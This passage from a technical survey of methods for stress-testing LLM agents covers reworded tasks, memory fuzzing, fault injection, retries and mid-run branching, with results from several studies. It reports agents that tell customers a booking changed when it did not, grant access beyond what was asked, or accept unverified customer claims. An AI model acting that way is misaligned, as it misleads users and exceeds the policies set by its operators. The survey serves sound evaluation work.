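3. It rewrites the task in several ways and discards any version that another query to a language model judges to have changed the user's intent.
4. A small, cheap model ranks the remaining versions by how hard it is to recover the intent from them.
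5. The agent runs the hardest versions. If one causes an error, the tool saves a description of the trick for use on other tasks.

The ranking uses a sum of log probabilities. If *I* is the intended action, written as a series of tokens, and *u*′ is the reworded task, the score is

Σᵢ log P(*I*ᵢ | *u*′, *I*₁, ..., *I*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the intended action has three tokens. If the small model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 after reading a plain request, the score is −0.43. After "Move it to Saturday. No, sorry, the day after that", the probabilities might fall to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, for a score of −2.12. The tool would therefore try that version first. The tricks it saved included hesitating between two options and splitting an amount across two sentences so the agent has to add.

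The errors it found could matter to a real user. One smart-lock agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, was asked to give a guest access every week, which the lock does not support. It gave the guest permanent access instead of refusing. When another user asked for guest access "tomorrow" without naming a time, the agent granted it for the whole day rather than asking which hours the user meant.

Feng and colleagues tested agents on 80 tool functions in five domains and counted the share of classes in which five attempts exposed at least one error. For valid financial requests to GPT-4o-mini, their tool exposed errors in 61.0% of classes, compared with 41.5% for a simpler method in which the generator revises its own variants. The tool outperformed the simpler method in all 45 combinations of domain, model and request type, by 0.7 to 19.5 percentage points.

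These percentages are not error rates, because an agent that fails at random in one run out of five, like agent A in the previous section, will usually fail at least once in five attempts, whatever the wording. Both methods reword the task, so the comparison shows which method's variants are harder. Measuring how much the rewording itself contributed would require five runs of each unchanged task.

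### Changing what the agent remembers

Some agents keep a persistent memory, a store of facts that carries over between conversations. An agent can misuse this memory even if every fact in it is correct, for example by retrieving the wrong record when a customer rephrases a question. In *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) look for these failures with a fuzzer called U-Fuzz, which changes either the question or the memory while keeping the other unchanged.

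Suppose the airline agent has stored that a customer's home airport is Boston and that she prefers aisle seats. She asks, "What's my home airport?"

| What changes | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Question: wording | "Which airport do I usually fly from?" | Still Boston |
| Question: target | "Which seat do I prefer?" | Aisle |
| Question: to something not in memory | "What's my dog's name?" | The agent says it doesn't know |
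| Memory: update | She moves, and her home airport becomes Denver | Denver |
| Memory: deletion | The agent deletes her home airport | The agent says it doesn't know |
| Memory: unrelated change | She now prefers window seats | Still Boston |

As with the altered date in the flight request, the answer to the seat question has to reflect the change. For questions with no answer in memory, U-Fuzz uses only invented or private details, because a model might answer a question about a public fact from its training. Each question in a comparison starts with its own copy of the memory, so that asking one can't change the memory used for the other.

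After each round, U-Fuzz keeps the variants that retrieved new records or new combinations of records and changes them further. It does not use failures to guide the search. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, U-Fuzz found 45 to 73 distinct failures in each of four memory systems with 8,000 executions. Random changes found 13 to 22, and choosing variants that a language model predicted would fail found 23 to 36, at most about half as many as U-Fuzz. What the system retrieves therefore seems to be a better guide to failures than a model's predictions.

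Changing the question revealed more failures than changing the memory in three of the systems. In Graphiti, which stores facts as a network of linked items, changing the memory revealed more (51 failures, compared with 40 from changing the question), so a tester who only rewords questions would miss many of its problems.

Some of these failures might never reach a user. U-Fuzz counts a failure when an outdated record ranks above its replacement, even if the agent still answers correctly. Meng and colleagues therefore also ran a version that had access only to the final responses, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It still found more failures than the two simpler methods they compared it with, but it couldn't show whether the agent had retrieved the wrong record or misread the right one.

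### Checking that the task is possible

Changing a task can also make it impossible. If a tester replaces "Sunday" with a day that has no flights, the agent cannot rebook the customer, and the correct response is to say so. A checker that looks only for a new booking would mark that run as a failure.

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, which separates agent errors from environment errors. Differential testing gives the same input to two independent systems and compares the results. Here, one system is the agent and the other is a planner that searches for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The planner tries the same actions available to the agent in a simulator, without using any information about how the agent makes decisions. When the agent fails, AIProbe attributes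 the failure to the agent if the planner succeeds, and to the environment if the planner finds no solution.

AIProbe generates varied tasks by dividing the range of each setting into equal intervals and sampling from every interval, so it also tries unusual values. It then uses a planner to check whether each task can be solved. In one test environment, the agent must reach a goal on a grid without stepping into lava. About 6,800 of the 10,000 generated tasks had no safe route. The standard agent solved all of the remaining 3,200 or so, but when Mehta and colleagues removed the information about lava from its model of the grid, it failed about 2,100 of them. Without the planner, the impossible tasks would have counted as failures, and both versions of the agent would have appeared to fail most of the time.

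The reliability of the attribution depends on the search. In a small grid the planner can try every route, but in a larger environment it may run out of time even when a solution exists. Mehta and colleagues allowed it 1.5 hours per configuration. They tested reinforcement-learning and planning agents in simulators, but no language models.

The idea should still work for the airline task, where a program could try every permitted sequence of lookups, changes and refunds on a copy of the database. Somebody would have to encode the airline's policy first, which is probably most of the work. The search might also find legitimate solutions that the test's designers missed, such as the policy loophole Opus 4.5 used.

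### When a variant changes the meaning

The main objection to all these methods is that a variant may not mean what the tester thinks. If a paraphrase changes "Sunday" to "the weekend", an agent that books Saturday has not made an error.

Cho and colleagues inspected 937 of LLMorph's violations by hand (their results section gives the number as 967) and found that about 62% were real errors. They sampled the same number from each combination of model, task and relation, so the 62% does not estimate how often a violation found in practice is a real error. Some relations were much more reliable than others.

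Faulty rewording was the most common cause of false alarms. One automatic misspelling changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", which arguably made it a different question. Other false alarms occurred because the software compared answers incorrectly. It sometimes treated "unknown" and a differently worded admission of ignorance as different answers. It also flagged a model that called Charles II the "son" of Charles I in one reply and his "successor" in another, though he was both.

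Agent testers can avoid most of the comparison errors by checking the final state of the database, because two booking records can be compared exactly. LLMorph had no comparison errors on a task with only three possible answers.

Faulty rewording is harder to prevent. U-Fuzz marks the parts of a question that must not change, such as the person and the time period, and rejects any variant that alters them. A language model may reject further variants, but its approval alone is not enough to accept one. IntenTest relies more on a model's judgment, on the grounds that checking a known intent is easier than working it out. Mistakes in this check matter more because IntenTest ranks versions that obscure the intent higher, so a version whose meaning has changed is likely to end up near the top of the list.

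Simple edits are safer than free rewriting. Inserting a word and changing capitalisation were among the relations that stayed accurate across several of LLMorph's tasks. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations written for the system under test and watching how the failure rate changes between versions. Some false alarms will remain, but if their rate is steady, a sudden rise in failures suggests that something has broken. He also lists designing relations for agents as an open research problem.

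### Why each variant needs repeated runs

The formal definition assumes *f* returns one result per input, but an agent can produce a different booking each time it is given the same request. If it succeeds in 80% of runs regardless of wording, one run of the original and one run of a paraphrase will have different outcomes 32% of the time.

Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests, for a total of ten runs each. Only 28% failed every time, and 38% failed in half the runs or fewer. Each test required a single reply to a short language task. Agents take many steps, so their results probably vary more.

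Rerunning a reworded task does not show whether the rewording changed its meaning. Of the false alarms caused by faulty rewording, 46% failed all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real errors. This makes sense, because a model that correctly answers a changed question will keep giving an answer that doesn't match the original one. A tester therefore has to read the reworded task as well as rerun it.

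With ten runs of each version, testers can detect only large effects. If the original succeeds in all ten, the variant must fail at least five times for a two-sided Fisher's exact test to put the probability of such a gap arising by chance below 5%. If the original succeeds in eight, the variant must fail at least eight times. Detecting smaller effects requires more runs or an average over many variants, which is how testers compute a prompt-robustness score.

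Testers can save money by running every variant once and repeating only those that fail. With 50 variants and an agent that fails 20% of the time regardless of wording, about ten will fail by chance. Running those ten and the original ten times each takes 110 more runs, for a total of 160, whereas running all 50 variants and the original ten times each would take 510. The tester should leave the first failure out of the final count, because the variant was selected for that failure. This shortcut will miss some variants that fail only occasionally, because they will pass their first run.

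## What happens when tools fail or return wrong data?

The airline agent can understand a request and still fail because the flight-change tool times out or the fare lookup returns last month's price. Fault injection means causing such failures on purpose. This is useful because rare failures seldom occur in repeated runs. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between agents, points out that some failures are also too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

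### How a fault injector works

A fault injector is a program that sits between the harness and the tools. A tester could, for example, use it to force a failure the first time the agent tries to change the flight.

1. Intercept: the injector receives the call to the flight-change tool, with its arguments, before the tool does.
2. Decide: it checks the call against the test plan ("first call to the flight-change tool") or draws a random number from a recorded seed.
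3. Act: it returns an error, delays the call, or forwards the call to the real tool and alters the result on its way back.
4. Log: it records the call, the fault and the result it returned.
5. Confirm: after the run, the tester checks that the false result actually entered the agent's context.

When a test simulates a timeout, the tool call may or may not have run. Suppose an agent tries to move a flight booking from Friday to Sunday. If the fault injector never forwards the call, the booking stays on Friday. If it forwards the call but withholds the reply, the booking moves to Sunday. The agent receives the same error message in both cases, so the log has to record whether the injector forwarded the call.

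Testers need to confirm that the agent called the tool they broke, because it may never do so. Counting a run without that call as a success would make the agent look more robust than it is.

### Visible and silent faults

Some faults come with an error message, and others look like normal results. The airline versions below are illustrations.

| Fault | Type | What the agent receives | What is true |
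|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Visible | "Request timed out" | The change may or may not have gone through |
| Missing tool | Visible | "Tool not available" | The agent cannot change flights |
| Changed schema | Visible | "Unknown argument: date" | The tool now calls this argument "new_date" |
| Wrong value | Silent | "Change fee: $45" | The fee is $75 |
| Stale data | Silent | "One seat left on Sunday" | Someone bought it an hour ago |
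| False success | Silent | "Status: success" | The booking is still for Friday |

Faults also differ in how long they last. If the flight-change tool fails only once, the agent should usually try again. If it fails on every call, the agent should eventually stop and tell the customer. An agent that retries forever passes the first test and fails the second, so a tester needs both. Some benchmarks, such as *ReliabilityBench* (2026), turn results like these into robustness scores.

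### Do agents notice?

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, October 2026) compared the two types of fault on 24 multi-step tasks, using small working programs as tools, including a file system and a travel-booking service. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in one version that reasons at length before acting and one that doesn't. Each of the 1,920 trials had at most one fault. Silent faults kept the format of a tool's result but changed its content, for example by shifting a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

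Before collecting data, Kraishan ran a self-test of the injector on every task. The test checked that clean runs contained no faults, that each fault fired exactly once, and that corrupting a result did not change the tool's real data.

| Fault | Fired | Agent reported a problem | Same final state as a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 99% | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 71% | 91.2% | 39.9% |
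| Changed schema | 74% | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 97% | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The missing-tool and changed-schema faults fired less often because the agent had to call the affected tool first. Kraishan left out the trials in which no fault fired. This keeps them from diluting the effect, but the remaining trials are those in which the agent happened to choose the affected tool.

Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with a visible fault and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. Even the 58.8% overstates how often agents detected wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. The wrong values therefore raised the rate by only 32 percentage points.

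Some of the missed values may have been impossible to catch. An agent can tell that a car's fuel level is wrong if it exceeds the tank's capacity, but it can't tell that a $75 fee has been changed to $45 unless it has seen the fee elsewhere. The detection rate includes both kinds of error. It is also based on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it is counted as having missed it.

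The baseline for the last column is 63.3%, which is how often two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state. Only the missing tool clearly lowered that figure. Wrong values seem harmless by this measure because it covers only the state of the environment, not what the agent told the user. An airline agent that quotes an incorrect fee of $45 and then books the right flight would count as fully recovered.

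The reasoning versions did not recover more often than their counterparts. They reported problems 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, one of which sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. Kraishan also added a line to the prompt telling the two Claude versions to check every result, but this had no measurable effect on detection.

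### A mix of faults taken from real reports

Kraishan chose the four faults and gave each the same number of trials. Real services don't fail in equal proportions, and many stay broken for longer than one call. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the mix of faults that developers report. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They collected bug reports and code changes from 1,774 public MCP projects and had GPT-4o classify 57,240 discussion threads by type of failure and how long it lasted. They then injected faults in the same proportions as the 13,824 failures that had a clear label.

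About 71% of those failures were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing replies. About 91% were permanent: the tool kept failing until somebody fixed it. These figures cover only reported failures, and developers are more likely to report a tool that always fails than one that fails intermittently. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call the mix a stress profile.

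The study ran 25 tasks with two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in three harnesses. Under faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. In Kraishan's study, most single faults left recovery within its normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered it, and retrying cannot restore a missing tool. The two studies used different models, tasks and scores, but whether faults persisted after a retry probably explains part of the difference.

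A permanent fault can also make a task impossible, so without a check like Mehta and colleagues' planner, nobody can tell how much of the 4.85-point drop a perfect agent would have avoided.

In 55 of the 450 runs with the fault profile (12.2%), the agent received no fault. In 17 of these, the agent answered without calling any tool. One agent, asked to convert units, did every conversion from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. Excluding all 55 runs increases the drop in the task-completion score from 60% to 67%.

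The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage. The LangChain harness seemed to handle faults best, but the comparison is not quite fair because its runs averaged 2.3 faults, compared with 8.6 for the plan-and-execute harness. A permanent fault has more chances to be triggered when a harness calls more tools.

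### Recording a run and changing one response

A developer who has found one failure usually wants to know whether a particular fix removes it. In July 2026, Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, presented a tool for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. The agent does the task with its real tools, and AgentCheck saves every tool response.
2. The agent does the task again. AgentCheck answers matching calls with the saved responses, except for one, which it changes.
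3. Fixed rules check what the agent did with the changed response, for example whether it invented a result after a timeout.
4. The developer adds a fix, such as an automatic retry, and the agent runs a third time with the same fault.
5. AgentCheck confirms the fix if every rule that failed in the second run passes in the third.

The saved responses make the runs easier to compare by keeping the tools' replies the same, but only for calls in the recording. AgentCheck sends any other call to the live tool. In the airline task, the first run has already moved the flight to Sunday, so an unrecorded lookup in the second run would return the changed booking. Mazumder and Lia therefore recommend tools that only read data or work in an isolated copy. Restoring the database to its exact earlier state requires a snapshot.

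The study tested five agents on 120 prepared scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults, with fixed tool responses. The table groups the faults into three categories of 40 scenarios each and shows how many scenarios each agent passed.

| Agent | Tool errors | Bad data | Malicious content | Total of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple tool loop | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
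| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reason-and-act loop | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every agent did worst when tools returned bad data. In one scenario, the user asked for the current population of India and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, with the year clearly marked. Three agents presented the old figure as current. The other two noticed the date and gave a recent estimate.

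Mazumder and Lia then tried fixes on Llama, the weakest agent. An automatic retry raised its score on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10. On stale data, Llama scored 3 of 10 with the retry and 4 of 10 without it. This is expected, since stale data produces no error to trigger a retry.

Retries also raised the score on permission errors from 3 to 10, but this gain reflects the test's design more than the value of retrying. The injector changes only one chosen call, so the second attempt reaches a working tool. A real agent without permission would still lack it when it retried.

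Small changes in these scores mean little. Llama passed 5 of the 10 permission scenarios in the main comparison and then 3 in this baseline, with the same suite and no fix either time. A developer should therefore repeat the third run before relying on a confirmed fix. Mazumder and Lia also point out that a confirmed fix covers only one fault in one scenario.

### Faults in the model's own replies

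An injector can also sit between the harness and the model. AgentChaos, a 2026 tool, intercepts the model provider's responses and alters them before the harness reads them. It can replace a reply with a server error, empty it, cut it off at 30% of its length, scramble its characters, or return a web page where the harness expects structured data. These faults test how well the harness handles odd model output, the same kind of handling in which Chen and colleagues found their agent-reactive bugs.

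AgentChaos has 65 fault settings. Of these, 48 apply one of six kinds of fault to either the text of a reply or its tool calls, with the fault occurring once, on every call, on 30% of calls at random, or on the first three calls only. The other 17 combine faults or place them at particular positions.

Its developers tested five agent systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Seed 1.8. With Claude, the faults lowered MapCoder's success rate by an average of 49 percentage points on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. MapCoder passes its work through a fixed series of steps. Three other multi-agent systems lost 18 to 24 points. The fifth system, a single agent with tools, lost less than one point, but on a different benchmark. The size of a drop also depends on how many tasks a system could solve without the faults.

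In the project page's own results, the four systems don't rank the same with every model, although the page claims they do and concludes that an agent's architecture determines its robustness. MapCoder lost the most with all four models, but MAD, a system in which several copies of a model debate, was the second most fragile with Claude and the most robust with GPT-5.2.

The developers report that truncated replies did more damage than crashes. A harness can catch a server error and try again, but a truncated reply may look complete. According to the project page, attempts to diagnose truncation from the agent's output were right only 4.3% of the time. The page gives little detail about how the developers obtained their figures.

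### How the agent learns about the error

After a tool call fails, what the model reads depends on the wording of the error message, where the harness puts it, and whether the harness keeps the failed call in the context. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, November 2026) tested whether the last two matter, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

The experiment used three kinds of error, each with a different correct response. After a temporary failure, the agent should repeat the call. After an error that names a bad argument, it should correct the argument. After a refusal of access, it should stop and tell the user. The model received the error either as an ordinary tool result or as a note in a user message, with or without a sentence of guidance such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

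When the error stayed in the tool result and the models had no guidance, five of the first six models repeated the call after a temporary failure at most 37% of the time. The same five almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors when the researchers moved the error into a note.

The note had a serious side effect in the Llama models, because its first version also removed the failed call from the context. When access was refused, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary tool result but in only 2% with the first version of the note. The figure rose to 100% when the failed call stayed in the context and the note followed it in a new user message. Other models gained little from this change, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse.

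Woo and colleagues built the improved version into the software that runs the model and tested it on two benchmarks. It raised success after explicit errors on ToolMaze by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. The software had to infer the kind of error from the error's wording, and on ToolMaze it gave the correct guidance for only 30% of explicit errors.

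If a test injects "503" where the production harness would send a full explanation in a new message, the measured recovery rate may not match what customers experience. The guidance in these experiments also told the model what to do, so the gains show that models follow advice but don't establish whether they can diagnose errors.

### Why a safe retry is not enough

Advice to retry can be dangerous when a tool changes something. If the flight change went through and only the reply was lost, a second attempt may charge the customer another $75. The standard protection is to make the operation idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The agent's harness attaches a unique ID to the request, and the airline's system ignores a second request with the same ID.

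*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested which problems this protection leaves unsolved. The November 2026 experiment replayed recorded model responses through a harness and interrupted the harness at chosen moments, such as just after the target system had made a change but before the harness had recorded it. A separate log in the target system showed what had happened.

The full version of the harness recorded each action before sending it, used IDs to prevent repeats, and, after a crash, checked the target system to find out what had happened (called reconciliation). In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, this version never repeated an action, while three simpler versions each did so in 117 trials.

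Xu then turned off only reconciliation. The harness still repeated nothing, but in all 100 trials where it crashed after the change, it could not determine whether the change had happened. With reconciliation, it could do so in every trial. The pattern was the same when the reply was lost or delayed instead of the harness crashing.

The request ID prevents the airline agent from charging the customer twice, but the agent still has to know what to tell the customer. It can find out by looking up the booking or, with some services, by sending the same ID again to get the original result. Xu's harness instead reported any unfinished action as uncertain, so the 100 out of 100 is partly due to its design.

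With its safeguards, the full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When its evidence files could not be written properly, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The study is a single-author preprint without peer review, based on 24 constructed cases and a target system that Xu controlled. No live model took part, so the study provides evidence about harnesses but not about how often a model would choose to retry.

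### Did the agent see the evidence first?

Reconciliation starts when something has visibly gone wrong. If the flight-change tool reports success without changing the booking, neither the agent nor the harness has an obvious reason to check. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) used this fault to question how testers interpret their results.

Suppose the injector blocks the change and returns "status: success". The agent tells the customer that she is now flying on Sunday. He and colleagues say that the agent has adopted the fault, because it has treated a false statement as fact. A tester might conclude that the agent trusts its tools even when the evidence contradicts them. But that depends on the order of events:

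- The agent looks up the booking, sees that it is still for Friday, and tells the customer it is for Sunday. It had contrary evidence and ignored it.
- The agent tells the customer the flight is on Sunday and then looks up the booking. The evidence came too late to prevent the false statement.
- The agent tells the customer the flight is on Sunday and never looks up the booking. It saw no contrary evidence at all.

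All three runs contain the same fault and the same false statement, so an ordinary adoption rate counts them the same way. But only the first run supports the claim that the agent ignored evidence. To tell the runs apart, a tester has to record when the contrary evidence entered the agent's context and when the agent first used the affected fact in a message or tool call.

He and colleagues did this for 141 runs of airline tasks with the blocked change. The table shows when each model saw the unchanged booking. The counts are calculated from their percentages.

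| Model | Before first use | Only afterwards | Never | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 27 |
| All runs | 57 | 27 | 57 | 141 |
| Runs that adopted the fault | 17 | 27 | 57 | 101 |

The agents adopted the fault in 101 runs (72%). In 44 of these, they eventually saw the unchanged booking, but they saw it before first using the false information in only 17 runs and afterwards in the other 27. A tester who reported that agents relied on false data "despite contrary evidence" in all 44 runs would be wrong about those 27.

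That claim should be measured over the 57 runs in which the agent saw the evidence in time. The agent adopted the fault in 17 of them, or 30%. GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for 29 of the 57 runs but only one of the 17 adoptions, so the other models together adopted the fault in 16 of 28 runs. In all 84 runs without timely evidence, the agent adopted the fault. This comparison can't prove that seeing the evidence made the difference, because the agents chose whether to look.

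DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both accepted the faulty tool result in every run, so an ordinary test would rate them as equally susceptible. However, Terra usually checked the booking too late, while DeepSeek never checked it before the end of a run. DeepSeek's 30 runs therefore don't show whether it would ignore contrary evidence.

An agent that never checks is still at fault, because He and colleagues included only cases in which the agent could have found the truth before using the false information, with the tools and permissions it had. Whether it should reread every booking after a success message depends on whether the check is worth an extra call. An agent that doesn't look may need a reminder or a harness that does the checking, but more lookups won't help an agent that disregards what it finds.

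In 115 matched pairs of runs, a small change to the interface, removing a cue to reread the reservation, reduced the number of runs in which the agent made this check from 61 to 18. None of the 18 checks came before the agent first used the false information. The number of runs in which the agent adopted the fault rose from 76 to 115.

Another fault should have been easier for agents to notice. The injector moved the return date of a round trip to before the outbound flight, and both dates appeared in the same tool result. The agents still adopted the false date in all 149 runs.

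Agents that saw the evidence late were more likely to stop endorsing the false booking by the end of the run. They did so in 26 of 27 cases, compared with 3 of the 17 in which they saw the evidence first. But a correction doesn't undo what the customer may already have done because of the false statement, such as cancelling her Friday hotel.

He and colleagues also tried to automate the timing analysis. Their best automated method correctly identified, in only 51% of the human-labelled runs, the exact step where the agent first relied on the false information. A program can fairly easily tell from the tool log when the evidence arrived, but deciding when a message first depends on a false fact still takes a careful reader.

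## How can a run be continued from its middle along a different path?

All the perturbations so far start a new run from the beginning, which is wasteful when the moment a tester wants to study comes late. To find out how the airline agent reacts when a customer disputes the change fee, the tester has to repeat the lookup and the fare check every time, and in some runs the agent will skip the fare check and never mention a fee. The tester can instead run the task once, save a snapshot of the agent and its environment just before the customer replies, and try many replies from there.

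*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) presents DIVERT, a tool from IBM Research that continues a customer-service agent's run from its middle along a different path.

### How DIVERT works

A user simulator, which is a language model with written instructions, plays the customer. DIVERT then works as follows:

1. The agent and the simulator complete the task one or more times. DIVERT saves a snapshot before each customer message.
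2. DIVERT takes the finished runs in turn, whether they succeeded or failed.
3. A language model reads the whole conversation, including the tool calls. It picks the customer message whose replacement should change the agent's behaviour most without changing what the customer wants. This is the branch point.
4. A language model writes three alternative messages for that point, with instructions to keep the customer's intent but challenge the agent in a new way.
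5. DIVERT keeps the alternative that is least similar to the original message.
6. It restores the snapshot, inserts the new message, and lets the agent and the simulator finish the conversation. The result joins the other runs, so DIVERT can branch from it later.

For step 5, a small model turns each message *u* into a list of numbers, φ(*u*), much as de Zarzà and colleagues did with solutions. The similarity of two messages is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

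sim(*u*, *v*) = φ(*u*) · φ(*v*) / (‖φ(*u*)‖ ‖φ(*v*)‖)

DIVERT picks the most unusual message and tests it, without trying to predict which message will cause a failure. In a check of 4,500 alternatives, the least similar message in each group of three had an average similarity score of 0.71, compared with 0.77 and 0.82 for the other two.

### One branch of the airline task

Suppose the agent has looked up the booking, checked the fare rule and written, "Moving to Sunday costs $75. Shall I go ahead?" In the first run, the customer answers, "Yes, that's fine, please go ahead," and the task succeeds. DIVERT selects that answer as the branch point. The similarity scores in this example are invented.

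| Alternative reply | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| "Sure, charge me the $75." | 0.82 |
| "Yes, but can I pay the fee with a voucher?" | 0.74 |
| "Your colleague waived that fee yesterday. Please just move me to Sunday." | 0.58 |

DIVERT selects the third reply. The lookup, the fare check and the agent's question stay unchanged, but the agent must now handle a waiver that isn't in its records. If the agent moves the flight for free, the checker finds that the $75 payment is missing and fails the run.

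Nakash and colleagues describe a real branch of the same kind. A customer wanted to cancel a reservation but had no proof of insurance, so the agent escalated the case instead of cancelling. In the branch, the customer supplied an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancelled the reservation even though the airline's record showed no insurance. Repeating the task might take a long time to reveal this failure, because language models that play customers tend to be cooperative and rarely bluff.

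### Results on τ-bench

The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark of airline, retail and telecom customer-service tasks. The table shows how many tokens each method used and in how many of the 50 airline tasks it found at least one failure.

| Agent | Full runs only | Full runs plus branches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 runs: 40 tasks, 1.1M tokens | 2 runs + 4 branches: 43 tasks, 1.0M |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 runs: 33 tasks, 0.86M | 2 runs + 4 branches: 38 tasks, 0.88M |
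| Llama 4 Maverick, small budget | 3 runs: 39 tasks, 1.1M | 2 runs + 4 branches: 40 tasks, 1.2M |
| Llama 4 Maverick, large budget | 7 runs: 44 tasks, 2.7M | 6 runs + 4 branches: 43 tasks, 2.9M |

Branching found failures in more tasks than full runs did for the first two agents, on about the same budget. For Llama 4 Maverick, it found failures in one more task at the smaller budget and one fewer at the larger. Nakash and colleagues report no error bars, so a gap of three tasks could be partly luck. They also ran the agents at temperature 0, so most of the variety among full runs probably came from the simulated customer. Full runs might do better against an agent at its usual temperature. All three models were old by late 2026.

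Reusing the beginning of a run saved only about 20% of the agent's tokens in the airline domain, where a branch took 3,273 tokens on average and a full run took 4,069. Only about 35% of a branched conversation came from the shared beginning, so the agent still had to produce most of the conversation. Choosing the branch point and writing the alternatives added about 430 tokens per branch, normally from a cheaper model. That figure looks too low to include input tokens, because the model has to read the whole conversation to choose a branch point.

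An ablation adds the parts of a method one at a time to show which ones account for the improvement. Each row uses 12 runs per task with GPT-OSS-120B and gives the mean across the three domains, which average about 93 tasks each.

| Method | Failed runs per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full runs | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full runs + 4 branches, with the simulator replying as usual | 15.1 | 75 |
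| The same, with a reply written to challenge the agent | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, with the least similar of three replies | 16.2 | 81 |

Branching alone found failures in three fewer tasks than full runs did. Adding challenging replies raised the count by five tasks, and choosing the least similar reply raised it by only one, a difference too small to mean much without error bars. DIVERT therefore seems to find new failures mainly because of what the customer says, and the snapshot means it takes less compute to say it at the right moment.

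Failures per token rise partly because a failed branch counts as much as a failed full run but uses fewer tokens. If four of the 12 runs each use 20% fewer tokens and the agent fails just as often, the rate rises from 13.6 to 14.6. That would explain about two-thirds of the first increase in the table.

### Failed runs and distinct bugs

Neither column counts distinct bugs. An agent that believes any claim a customer makes could accept a false waiver in one task, a false insurance number in another and a false promise of an upgrade in a third. DIVERT would report three failing tasks even though the same bug caused them all.

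Branches can also inherit a failure that happened before they split. If the agent changed the wrong passenger's booking before the split, every branch may fail for that reason, whatever the customer says next.

Branches from the same run share its beginning, so they are not independent runs. Two full runs and four branches have only two separate beginnings, whereas six full runs have six. If the agent makes a certain early mistake in 1 of 10 runs, six full runs have a 47% chance of including it (1 − 0.9⁶), while two have a 19% chance. Branching works better for finding failures late in the conversation, and fresh runs work better for early ones. DIVERT also picks replies because they are unusual, so the share of branches that fail does not estimate how often real customers would encounter a failure.

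Branching can also be used to look for successes. *EnCompass*, a framework for programming agents, searches a program's possible execution paths to make the agent more reliable. *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) tried something similar with coding agents. It saved promising states during a run, restored them for a new agent if the run failed, and compared this with starting over. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and a budget of one million tokens per attempt, starting over succeeded in 17 of 25 attempts (five on each of five tasks) and branching succeeded in 6, which shows how strongly a branch can depend on the state it inherits.

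One reason was that a snapshot preserves mistakes as well as progress. When the restored machine held a plausible but wrong fix, the new agent often left it in place and edited the code around it. This hurts a search for successes, and in a search for failures it raises the number of failures without revealing anything new. The comparison with DIVERT is loose, because Graviet and Shah's new agents started without the earlier agent's context. Graviet works for Daytona, which sells the sandboxes used in the experiment, so the result went against the company's interest.

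### Does the customer still want the same thing?

A branch is a fair test only if the checker's expected result still applies. If the airline customer replies, "Forget it, just refund me," a correct agent won't move her to Sunday, but the checker will still look for a Sunday flight. Choosing the least similar reply makes this mismatch more likely, much as favoring obscure wordings did in IntenTest.

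Nakash and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B the purpose of an airline task and a single customer message, and asked whether the message pursued that purpose. Over more than 700 comparisons, the model classified 25.27% of the branched messages as failing to pursue it, compared with 28.12% of the messages they replaced. Branching therefore doesn't seem to make the simulator worse, but more than a quarter of the messages were doubtful in both groups, which is a lot.

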